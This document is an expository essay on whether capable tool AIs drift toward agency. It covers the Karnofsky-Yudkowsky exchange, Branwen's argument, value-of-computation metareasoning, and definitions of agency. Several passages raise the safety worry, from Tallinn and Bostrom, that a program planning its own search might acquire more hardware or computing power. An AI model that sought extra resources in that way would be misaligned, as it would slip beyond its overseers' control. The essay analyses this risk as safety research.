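# Why Capable AI Tools Come to Control Their Own Computation

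## Tool AI, agent AI and the argument that tools need to choose

A tool AI only computes and reports answers, and leaves every action in the world to people. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of an objective. The route planner on a phone is a tool because it shows a way across town and the driver decides whether to take it. A self-driving car may run much the same route-planning code, but it is an agent because it also steers.

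The distinction between tool AI and agent AI comes from the debate about AI safety. Many scenarios that worry people in that debate involve a very capable system that acts on a badly specified objective, too fast or too cleverly for anyone to stop it. If an equally capable system only answered questions, people would still decide what happened next.

One objection to this hope is that customers often would rather have a job done for them than get advice on how to do it. A less obvious, technical objection is that a program answering a hard question has to make many small decisions about its own work, such as which possibilities to examine, which to drop and when to stop. A program that makes these decisions well should give better answers than one that follows a fixed routine. Developers who want the best possible tool may therefore end up building something that behaves like an agent toward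 its own computation, even if it never acts on anything outside the computer.

### Karnofsky's two-step program

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the tool proposal while assessing the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. In May 2011 he spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who donated to the institute, and they continued to argue by email until late June. Karnofsky reasoned that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the calculation instead of acting on it. Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011) includes his sketch of such a program. It takes a fixed list of possible actions A and fixed data D. For each action a, a prediction function f calculates the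 outcome f(a, D), and a function U scores that outcome by what the user asked for. The program selects the action with the highest U(f(a, D)) and ends with the instruction "report".

When Karnofsky asked which part of this worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function. He argued that calculating is itself an activity in the world, and that a powerful enough program might take over more hardware to produce or check an answer. He asked what the system would do with a really hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and what mechanism would guarantee that the work had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky didn't see how this could go wrong, because the function would apply a formula to an action and some data and return a prediction, like any other calculation. Tallinn thought that the prediction function had come to hide all the real problems.

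A year later, Karnofsky (2012) gave the idea its best-known form in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, while the agent executes the action. Wherever programmers can separate these two steps, they can build a tool instead of an agent, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. His main example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the result can change a setting and get another. The program isn't trying to increase any quantity in the world, so it has no reason to trick anybody. Karnofsky wrote that describing such a program as "wanting" something was "a category error".

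He expected large benefits from this. People could inspect the system's reasoning without fear of deliberate deception, and they could test a proposed objective by reading the plans it led to before letting any machine pursue it. Critics objected that a good scoring function would need to collect data, which is already a kind of acting. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed. It can recommend collecting more, and at most it can take a few preset, harmless actions, such as querying a search engine.

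Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in the second step, which is what the program does with the best action after finding it. He left almost entirely open how the program finds that action in the first step. In the 2011 sketch, it tries every action on the list.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had raised this point four years earlier in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He wrote that a machine that only answers questions still "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what knowledge to acquire and choose efficient ways to solve the problem. Karnofsky found the passage vague and replied that it ignored the comparison with modern software, which seems to optimize powerfully and still run as a tool. His reply appears in full in the repost *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012).

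Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) criticized the line of the sketch that loops through every possible action. Google Maps does not check every route, because there are far too many. A planner has to search by generating candidate solutions, usually piece by piece, and testing them as it goes. Yudkowsky's example was a standard method called A-star search. At each step, the program adds the length of each partial route to an estimate of the distance left, then extends the route with the smallest total. A faster variant gives the estimate more weight, but guarantees only that the route's length is within a known factor of the shortest.

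For harder problems, even that much isn't feasible. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but mathematicians and programmers needed about thirty years to prove that 20 moves are enough for any position. Scoring an answer is very different from finding one. A planner's output therefore depends partly on how it scores options and partly on which options its search happened to examine.

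Yudkowsky also doubted that most software waits for human approval. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, and a car changes the fuel mix without the driver's. Reallocating memory is already a very small example of a program managing its own computation. The "report" step is also less simple than it sounds. If a player asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the accurate answer is a tree of billions of move sequences.

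The exchange did not settle the matter. Karnofsky had once thought the tool-agent distinction might explain why so few AI experts seemed worried. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he said he no longer believed the experts had strong reasons of this kind not to worry, though he could still accept the distinction itself. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* (2023), Ben West asked which side had forecast better.

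### Networks, rewards and policies

The fullest version of the argument uses terms from machine learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, usually arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. To train a network, engineers run it on examples, measure its error and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. A language model is a neural network that works on text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then the program running it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

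Reinforcement learning, unlike training on examples, doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers. The learner tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Its policy is the rule that maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each action, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. This is hard because the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, as when an early move in a chess game decides the result forty moves later.

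The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards often counting for less. For a driver, the state might be the current junction, the action a turn, and the reward the negative of the number of minutes spent on the next stretch of road.

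The definition covers computation as well as physical movement. A state can be a half-finished calculation and an action can be its next step, with a small penalty for every step and a reward at the end for a good answer.

### Branwen's two claims

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies this frame to nearly everything an AI system does. The "want" is a figure of speech, because the pressure comes from users, competitors and the nature of the problems, not from any desire in the software. The essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse.

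The economic claim is that agents beat tools because they act faster and replace people. Branwen cites Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If human review takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, improving the software can't make the system more than twice as fast. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In chess tournaments for human-computer teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and in the end mostly prepared openings. Users also want results, such as reaching their destination, rather than directions for getting there. These advantages could exist even if tools and agents computed exactly the same answers.

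The claim about intelligence is that a system that chooses what to compute, what to look at and what to learn from will give better answers, or equally good ones for less work, even when people want only the answer. This is the claim that applies to the computation inside the tool, and Karnofsky's second step offers no defense against it.

In active learning, a program picks the examples it wants labeled. A result that Branwen takes from a survey of the field shows that nearly all of the advantage comes from letting each choice depend on the previous label. In the simplest case, the program has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1. Every point below the threshold has the label "no", every point above it has the label "yes", and each label costs money. With randomly chosen points, locating the threshold to within a thousandth takes on the order of a thousand labels. A program that always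 asks about the middle of the remaining interval needs ten, because each label halves the interval. Ten points fixed in advance, however well spaced, would narrow the interval only to about a tenth.

Statisticians have also long known that researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Sometimes even a little choice is enough. If customers join the shorter of two randomly picked queues, rather than one picked at random, the longest waits become far shorter. Adding a third or fourth option helps little more.

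But halving an interval is a one-line rule, and nobody would fear a program for following it. The example shows that choosing helps, but not that whatever does the choosing is an agent in any sense that should worry Karnofsky.

### Where a system can choose

Branwen sorts the opportunities for choice by level, from the inside of a single calculation out to the physical world.

| Level | What there is to choose | Example |
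|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | Which parts of the input to process, what to fetch from memory, how long to go on | A network spends extra steps on the hard parts of an image |
| In training | Which examples to use next, how large a correction to make to the weights | A learned rule sets the size of each correction |
| In data selection | Which new data to ask for | An image classifier requests labels for the photos it would learn most from |
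| In network design | The number of layers and other settings that engineers usually fix by hand | A program proposes designs, trains them and compares the results |
| In the environment | Experiments and other actions outside the system | The Go program AlphaGo plays games and meets positions absent from its human examples |

The list mixes different kinds of choices. At the three middle levels, a separate program often makes the choices before anyone uses the finished network. A network designed by automated search can be just as rigid in use as one designed by an engineer. The last level, if it means real experiments rather than simulated games, is no longer tool AI. The first level has the clearest examples of what can happen inside a working tool. These are internal actions, which are choices meant to affect the system's own computation, such as which branch to search or when to stop.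 Even there, Branwen uses the word "action" loosely, to include attention, a mechanism by which a network computes how much weight to give each part of its input.

Branwen points out that a network trained only to reduce its error will compute for as long as it can on every problem, so engineers penalize each extra step, and the network learns to finish early on easy cases. Branwen also says that systems that choose their own computations are harder to build, may need more data and can take far more computation to train, and that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Branwen still expects these systems to perform better eventually, and their advantage to grow as tasks get harder. The evidence is mostly a long series of separate papers on individual mechanisms, and Branwen is extrapolating from them when predicting that the gains add up in a single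 system with all of the mechanisms.

The essay also uses Karnofsky's favorite example, Google Maps, against him. Google Maps collects data from the drivers who follow its advice, and their driving changes the traffic it reports on. Branwen supposes that Google is always running experiments on those users to increase their use of the service. Viewed as one system, the map and the company's experiments are an agent with usage as its reward. That may well be right, but it concerns the business around the program, and the route search itself could stay as Karnofsky described it.

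### The five premises

Branwen does not set out the argument in steps, but it depends on five premises, which can be accepted or rejected separately. For example, someone could accept the first four and still agree with Karnofsky that a system that only reports its answers is safe.

1. Computations differ in value. Some steps change the final answer a great deal and most hardly change it at all. If every step were equally useful, there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them.

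2. The value of a computation depends on what the system learns during the run, so the choice belongs inside the system. If engineers could work out the best sequence beforehand, they could fix it and leave the program nothing to decide. A person could in principle approve each step, but not at millions of steps a second.

3. Choosing computations for their expected results is a form of agency. Internal agency is the name used here for a system's control over its own computation when it works in this way, and it comes in degrees. The program that halves an interval has very little of it, if any. One that predicts what several lines of reasoning would yield, and picks among them on that basis, has more.

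4. Competition selects systems that do it. Better answers have to be worth the extra cost and difficulty, and developers have to be unable to get most of the benefit from simpler fixed rules. The essay's shortest argument at this point is that an agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act.

5. Internal agency carries the dangers of agency. This was Tallinn's worry in 2011, and Nick Bostrom, in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Branwen quotes, warned that software which plans its own search might also plan to acquire more computing power. For the premise to hold, control over which branch to search next has to lead somehow to effects outside the computer, either because the computation itself has side effects or because the system comes to select actions in the world as a means to better answers.

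## How much a computation is worth

The argument's first two premises are that computations differ in value, and that the value of each one depends on what the system has learned so far in the run. Decision theorists and AI researchers worked out the mathematics behind both long before anyone argued about tool AI.

Sezener's *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) gives the example of a chess player in a tournament who leans toward moving a pawn but isn't sure. The player can analyze the pawn move more deeply, study a bishop move that looks second best, or look for a move they haven't considered yet. All three are internal actions that use clock time, which may matter more later in the game. Each is worth something only if it could lead to a better move.

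### From information to computation

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how much a person should pay for information before making a decision. The information is worth as much as it can be expected to improve the decision, so information that can't change the decision is worth nothing.

According to Hay, Russell and colleagues' *Selecting Computations* (2012), James Matheson applied the same idea to calculation in 1968, treating the choice of what to calculate as a decision problem of its own. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing a chess program's lines of search in this way. Good also distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from type II, which takes them into account.

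Eric Horvitz took up the idea at Stanford, where he worked on medical software. His 1987 paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, proposes that a program short of time should weigh the benefit of computing further against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) works through a case from intensive care. A 75-year-old patient suddenly struggles to breathe, and a program has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If they aren't, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia.

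The right advice depends on whether the probability of lung failure is above some threshold. The program can't calculate that probability at once, but it can find upper and lower bounds and keep narrowing the gap. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, further computing can't change the advice and only delays treatment. On a test network of 37 medical variables, the gap halved about every 36 seconds, and the estimate could cross the threshold well before the calculation finished. Much of the remaining work would then make the probability more exact without helping the patient.

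Around the same time, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald described the problem as a sequence of decisions, with an explicit model of what each computation might return. They used this approach to control search in the board game Othello. Most later definitions of a computation's value are based on their work, which they set out most fully in 1991.

### The metalevel decision problem

Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform, as distinct from performing them. Hay and colleagues define it as a Markov decision process in which the "world" is the calculation itself. The program eventually has to pick one of several options, whose true values it doesn't know. The process has these parts:

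- A state is the list of results so far. It starts empty.
- In every state, the program can run another computation or stop.
- Each computation costs c and adds its result to the list. The earlier results determine how likely each new result is.
- When the program stops, it takes the option that looks best and receives that option's expected value.

Let μᵢ(s) be the expected value of option i given the results in state s. Stopping in state s yields the largest μᵢ(s). If a program runs N computations and ends in state S, its average score is the expected value of max μᵢ(S) − cN. A metalevel policy is a rule that maps each state to the next computation or to stopping, and the best policy has the highest average score.

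The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from running it, minus the loss from using time and computing resources on it. Because one computation may be useful only together with others, the exact definition assumes that the program continues in the best possible way afterwards, and it also subtracts the losses from any further computations. If no computation has a positive value, the program should stop computing.

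This problem resembles the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. Many game programs use a bandit rule to choose their simulations. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program estimates how good a move is by playing out many quick, partly random games that begin with it. Under a popular rule, UCT, each move's score is its average result plus a bonus for moves that have seldom been tried, and the program next simulates the move with the highest score.

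A gambler who pulls a bad lever loses real money, but a program that simulates a bad move only uses a little computing time, as it would for a good one. Sezener and Dayan (2020) point out in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* that the program incurs no regret from a move it only simulates. A bandit rule still steers away from moves that currently look poor, even when checking one of them would be the most useful thing to do. It also doesn't determine when to stop, because the standard bandit problem assumes the gambler plays forever, whereas a chess program eventually has to move.

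### Three options and two looks

Hay and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, so its average value is 0. Option 2 is equally likely to be worth 1.75 or 0.25, so its average value is 1. Option 3 has a known value, L. The program can look at option 1 or option 2 to learn that option's exact value, and each look subtracts 0.2 from the program's final score.

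Suppose that L is 0. If the program looks at nothing, it takes option 2 and gets 1 on average. If it looks at option 1 first, half the time it finds 1.5 and takes it. The other half it finds −1.5 and takes option 2, which is still worth 1 on average. Its average result is then (1.5 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 1.05, which is 0.05 more than it gets without looking.

If it looks at option 2 first, half the time it finds 1.75 and takes it. If it finds 0.25 instead, it should look at option 1 too, where it has an even chance of finding 1.5 and otherwise takes the 0.25. After subtracting 0.2 for the second look, this gives an average of (1.5 + 0.25)/2 − 0.2 = 0.675. The table shows the totals for L = 0 and for L = 1, where stopping at once is also worth 1.

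| L | First look | After a good result | After a bad result | Expected total | Gain over stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Option 1 | Take 1.5 | Take option 2, worth 1 | (1.5 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | Option 2 | Take 1.75 | Look at option 1, worth 0.675 | (1.75 + 0.675)/2 − 0.2 = 1.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | Option 1 | Take 1.5 | Look at option 2, worth (1.75 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 1.175 | (1.5 + 1.175)/2 − 0.2 = 1.1375 | 0.1375 |
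| 1 | Option 2 | Take 1.75 | Look at option 1, worth (1.5 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 1.05 | (1.75 + 1.05)/2 − 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.2 |

The program should look at option 1 first when L = 0 and at option 2 first when L = 1. The order switches at L = 0.4. It depends on L because option 3 is the fallback, even though options 1 and 2 are unchanged and neither look reveals anything about option 3. When option 3 is worth 1, a bad result for option 2 is useful because the program can switch from an option worth 0.25 to a much better one, but when option 3 is worth 0, even the bad version of option 2 is better.

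The statistician John Gittins proved that, in certain bandit problems, each slot machine has a score that depends only on its own record, and the gambler should always play the machine with the highest score. The example shows that no such score exists for computations. No fixed ranking of computations is right in every context, so a good policy must consider the context.

We can also use the example to test the second premise directly, by comparing the best adaptive policy with the best plan fixed in advance. With L = 1, the best fixed plan is to look at option 2 and then decide, for a gain of 0.175. Looking at both options regardless gains only 0.1. The adaptive policy, which looks at option 1 only after bad news about option 2, gains 0.2. With L = 0, the best policy looks at option 1 and then stops whatever it finds, so a fixed plan does equally well. In this example, letting the program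 choose as it goes never does worse than a fixed plan if choosing takes no computation, but the benefit ranges from zero to modest.

### Looking one step ahead

Calculating the exact value of a computation means considering everything the program might do afterwards, which is rarely feasible. A common shortcut is the one-step policy. It assumes that the program will run at most one more computation, and picks the one that would then be worth most. (The literature calls this policy "myopic".)

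One-step policies tend to stop too early because it often takes several results to change a decision. In the example with L = 0, a one-step policy values looking at option 2 at −0.2, which is just the penalty for looking, since no single result about option 2 would change the program's choice. The true value is 0.0125. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever a one-step policy continues, the best policy continues too, so a one-step policy never continues when it should stop.

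*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits costs 20. Not evacuating therefore has an expected cost of 2, so the manager would evacuate. One weather simulation that predicts no serious damage lowers the chance to 5% and the expected cost of not evacuating to 1. This only ties with evacuating, so a single simulation can't improve the decision. A second reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 3.3% and the expected cost to 0.67, which makes not evacuating the better choice. The chance of two reassuring results in a row is about 85%. But if simulations cost anything at all, a one-step policy, which values each simulation as if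 it were the last, would never run the first one.

The shortcut works perfectly when each computation helps less than the one before. Otherwise, it can do noticeably worse than the best possible policy. Callaway and colleagues tested several policies on artificial problems with two to five options and a small penalty for each simulation. The best possible policy averaged 0.66 and the one-step policy 0.60. A program that always used its full allowance of simulations averaged only 0.20, because it kept running simulations it didn't need. But when the penalty was very low, using the full allowance was about as good as the policy they had trained to choose simulations.

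Better shortcuts look further ahead. One of Hay and colleagues' policies considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same option. Sezener and Dayan also count what the program could learn after its first move. In their example, a person chooses between a room with two boxes and a room with five, then opens one box. Each box is equally likely to hold nothing or $100, so a planner that only averages over the boxes would value both rooms at $50. But if the person can peek inside the boxes after choosing a room, the room with two boxes is worth $75 and the room with five almost $97.

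Hay and colleagues also tried their approach in Go, on the small 9×9 board, with a strong program called Pachi. One version used UCT throughout. The other calculated, for each possible move, an upper limit on the benefit of simulating it further. It simulated the move with the highest limit and stopped when all the limits were very low. Deeper in the search it still used UCT, because the researchers had no better rule for those positions. Both versions could save unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the second version won 64% of its games against the first. Its advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations per move, because stopping early is risky when simulations are scarce and saving them helps little when they are plentiful.

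The result is solid, but UCT already chooses each simulation based on the results of earlier ones. The match compared two ways of choosing computations, and choosing them by their value for the decision worked better. It did not measure how much a program gains from choosing its computations at all.

### Deciding how to decide

Working out which computation to run next is also a computation, and the discussion so far leaves out the time it takes. A program could try to work out whether that time is well spent, but this would take still more time.

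In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, David Thorstad describes a person deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, the person can choose a way of thinking about it, and before that, a way to choose that way of thinking, and so on. Philosophers call this the regress problem. Each level takes much more work to solve than the one below, while the benefits soon shrink.

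Results from computer science suggest that even the first level is hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proved that dividing thinking time among several options is NP-hard, even when evaluating each option is extremely simple. This means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studied planners for which delay matters, such as a drone that has to fight gravity while it plans. It found that metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, which theorists consider a modest increase. Optimal metareasoning was still impractical, so the paper turned to approximations.

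One solution is to use a top level that takes so little computation that nobody needs to optimize it. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) divides a program's total time into the time it spends working on the answer, the time it spends planning how to work, and a small, constant amount of time for the formula that divides time between the first two.

In the simplest case, there is no planning, and the program only has to decide when to stop. The value of its answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), which rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. Each second of delay reduces that value by c. The program should stop when another second would improve the answer by less than c, which happens at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is after 9.16 seconds. If c doubles to 0.08, it should stop after 2.23 seconds.

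The program can spend some of its time planning, which increases k and makes the remaining time more productive. At k = 0.1, an answer worth 90% of the full value takes 23 seconds without planning. If each second of planning adds 0.1 to k, the formula gives 3.8 seconds of planning and 4.8 seconds of work, for a total of 8.6. If each second adds only 0.004, any planning makes the total longer. Using the formula requires an advance estimate of how much planning helps, which Horvitz and Breese expected to get by measuring performance on past problems.

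Quick, approximate metareasoning may work better than either perfect metareasoning or none. Sezener argues that perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none because it takes so much computation, and compares this to training a neural network, where many quick, rough corrections to the weights usually work better than a few exact ones. In the tornado problem, Callaway and colleagues counted the time their program spent choosing simulations. Each choice took a few milliseconds, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Over a 24-hour deadline, the time spent choosing reduced the number of simulations by at most one, and the program still made better evacuation decisions than one that divided its simulations evenly among the cities. The scenario was hypothetical, and it suits metareasoning well because the simulations are so slow. Spending milliseconds on each choice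 would be impractical for a program whose basic steps take a microsecond.

### Bounded optimality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) dealt with the regress more thoroughly by changing what designers should optimize. Type II rationality requires the best sequence of computations for each decision, and finding that sequence may take longer than the decision allows. The paper instead compared whole programs. A program l is bounded-optimal if, among all programs that can run on the machine M, it maximizes V(l, M, E), the average score in the set of environments E.

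This removes the regress because the score already reflects the time spent on every kind of thinking. A program that spends too long deciding what to compute acts late and scores badly. A program that uses a crude rule for choosing computations scores better if the rule saves enough time. A best program must also exist. As Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence*, a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them does as well as any other. Finding it is hard because even a computer with eight megabytes of memory, a normal size for 1995, can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs.

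Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a much simpler machine, which sorts mail by reading handwritten zip codes. It can read a code with any of several procedures, each with a known running time and accuracy, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the next letter always arrives after a fixed time, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that finishes before then. If the value of sorting a letter instead falls by a fixed amount each second, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest accuracy minus the value lost while it runs.

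When letters arrive at random times, the best program can be a sequence that runs a quick procedure first and then slower ones, so that some answer is ready if the next letter comes early. In simulations, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure at the arrival rate that suited both, using no more computing power. An ordinary algorithm can work out the best sequence before the machine handles its first letter.

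The provably best programs for the mail sorter make almost no choices of their own. They run one fixed procedure, or work through a fixed list of procedures until the next letter interrupts them. This mainly shows what happens when the second premise doesn't apply, because Russell and Subramanian defined a program for this machine as a fixed sequence, which ruled out adaptive ones. The model also leaves little to learn during a run, since the accuracy of every procedure is known beforehand and the output of one gives no reason to change the order of the rest. For future work, Russell and Subramanian suggested studying search programs that decide at every step what to examine next.

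### Policies worked out in advance

The second premise has another problem, even where results matter. The theory shows that a program that reacts to its results can beat one that follows a fixed sequence of steps. But a metalevel policy is just a rule that maps states to computations, and a designer may be able to work out the whole rule before the program runs.

The example with three options has nine states: one before any look, four after one look and four after both. With L = 1, the best policy is to look at option 2 and take it if it is worth 1.75, and otherwise to look at option 1, taking it if it is worth 1.5 and taking option 3 if not. A program that follows these fixed rules does exactly as well as one that calculates the value of each look, and it saves the time the calculation would take.

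The same can be true when nobody can predict how long a run will last. In another example from Hay and colleagues, one option succeeds half the time, and a second succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with each rate equally likely. The program can simulate the second option any number of times, with a small penalty for each simulation. Only the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures matters. For a suitable penalty, the best policy is to continue until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, and although a run will almost certainly end, there is no limit to how long it might take. The policy can be written in a single line of code, and it does better than any fixed number of simulations.

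Researchers have long recommended preparing policies in advance. Horvitz and colleagues suggested it in 1989 for cases where live metareasoning would take too much computation, and Russell and Wefald developed a general method for doing part of the metareasoning beforehand.

How far a designer can take this depends on the size of the problem. With five options and up to 24 simulations that each succeed or fail, a complete table would need entries for about 131 million states, and Callaway and colleagues calculated the exact best policy for problems of this size. With 25 options and the same number of simulations, the table would need more than ten billion billion entries. For larger problems, designers have to use a compact rule that does some of the calculation during the run. The tornado program uses four numerical weights, which the researchers tuned in advance and then fixed. At every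 step, it applies those weights to fresh estimates of how much each possible simulation would improve the decision, then runs the simulation with the highest score.

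## When choosing a computation counts as agency

The third premise is that choosing computations for their expected results is a form of agency. Whether that is true depends on the meaning of "agent", which AI researchers have never agreed on. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings wrote that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), they were the first to describe AI agency as a matter of degree. Their weak notion of agency requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely reactions to the surroundings and some initiative toward goals. Their stronger notion includes human-like properties such as beliefs, intentions and obligations.

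In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen defends the premise by arguing that an algorithm and its environment form a series of layers with no hard boundary between them. The layers run from the core of the program to the most distant part of its surroundings, and a program can do more if it can model and control more of them. On this view, choosing what to fetch from memory differs from choosing where to steer a car only in how far out the effect is. This is a good reason to use the same mathematics for both, but that mathematics also fits a thermostat and the rule that halves an interval, so we can't use it to determine which systems are agents.

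### When goals make the best description

One approach is to ask whether treating a system as having goals helps people predict what it will do. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone could trace the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), which would take far too long. They could also work from its program (the design stance), or assume it will make the most rational move given the rules and the information it has (the intentional stance). Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent did best to treat the machine as if it had beliefs and goals.

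Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defined an intentional system as one whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and assuming that it will act on them. The definition is broad. Dennett applied the strategy to clams, apple trees and thermostats, and even to lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting the best path to the ground. The choice of stance also depends on the predictor's purpose, so someone playing against a computer can treat it as an intentional system while someone repairing it treats it as a machine.

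Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggested a stricter condition, that attributing a goal should explain something a description of the mechanism doesn't. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensations. Describing all these behaviors as food-seeking shows what they have in common, which a description of the animal's physiology probably wouldn't. A thermostat has one mechanism that closes one switch, so attributing a desire for warmth to it explains nothing that the wiring doesn't.

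Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's choice of stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let M_d be the probability of the recorded behavior averaged over all the device explanations, and M_g the same average over all the goals. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

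P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times as likely as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as likely. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a distant balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, but one that followed the walls did not.

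The same calculation could be made for a sequence of computations. A program that always tests the middle of an interval can be described as a device in one line, and "find the threshold with few labels" is about as short, so the two descriptions would be close in length. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the same "knife edge". Their AlphaGo example favors the agent description. AlphaGo contains a network that proposes moves by reacting to the board, without any search. Describing this network as a device means listing a huge number of weights, whereas describing it as wanting to win at Go takes a few words. A large network trained to pick computations could therefore count as an agent on this definition without ever predicting what a computation will return.

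### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* classifies systems by the kind of problem they solve. A selection process can try any option in its search space, get feedback on each and keep the best, and only its final output matters. Karnofsky's two-step program is a selection process. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't fly several paths and keep the best one, and every turn it makes affects which turns are possible later.

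Demski points out that a good search has a controller inside it. Choosing which option to evaluate next is control because each evaluation uses processing power that the program can't get back. The controller's goal is to quickly find what the search is looking for, and it may plan its next evaluation with a search of its own. The program needs less of this control when each evaluation takes little computation, and none when it has enough computation to check every option, as in Karnofsky's sketch.

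This definition supports the third premise more directly than the other definitions do, but thermostats are controllers too. Demski informally ranks several controllers, starting with bottle caps, which have no real sensors or moving parts, and moving up through thermostats, plants and guided missiles. Chess programs, which control a game by searching through possible moves, seem clearly agent-like to Demski, who suspects that agency begins somewhere before that point but doesn't say where. Demski also wonders whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analyzing the same one.

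Others define an optimizer by its results. On one such definition, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* rejects this definition because it counts too much as an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan's liver keeps his bank balance far higher than it would be if he were dead, but it isn't optimizing his bank balance. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adds a case in which the definition misses a real optimizer. A fairly good Go player doesn't know that a champion is standing behind him, ready to take over if he leaves or plays badly. Removing the player would improve his side's chances, yet he is obviously trying to win.

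The same mistake is easy to make with tools. A faster memory chip can improve every answer a program gives under a time limit, but it doesn't choose any computations. To show that a component chooses, one has to look at how it works. Filan wants a definition that people could check against a program's source code without running it. He counts gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers to raise a score, as an optimizer because he can see that each step improves the score a little. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that met his requirements.

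### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose an experimental test. They call a system an agent if changing how its actions affect the world would change its policy. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it won't change shape if the pipe gets wider. They argue that the method in *Agents and Devices* could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it uses only what a system did. The method also has trouble with systems that make a single yes-or-no choice, since the device description is already as short as possible.

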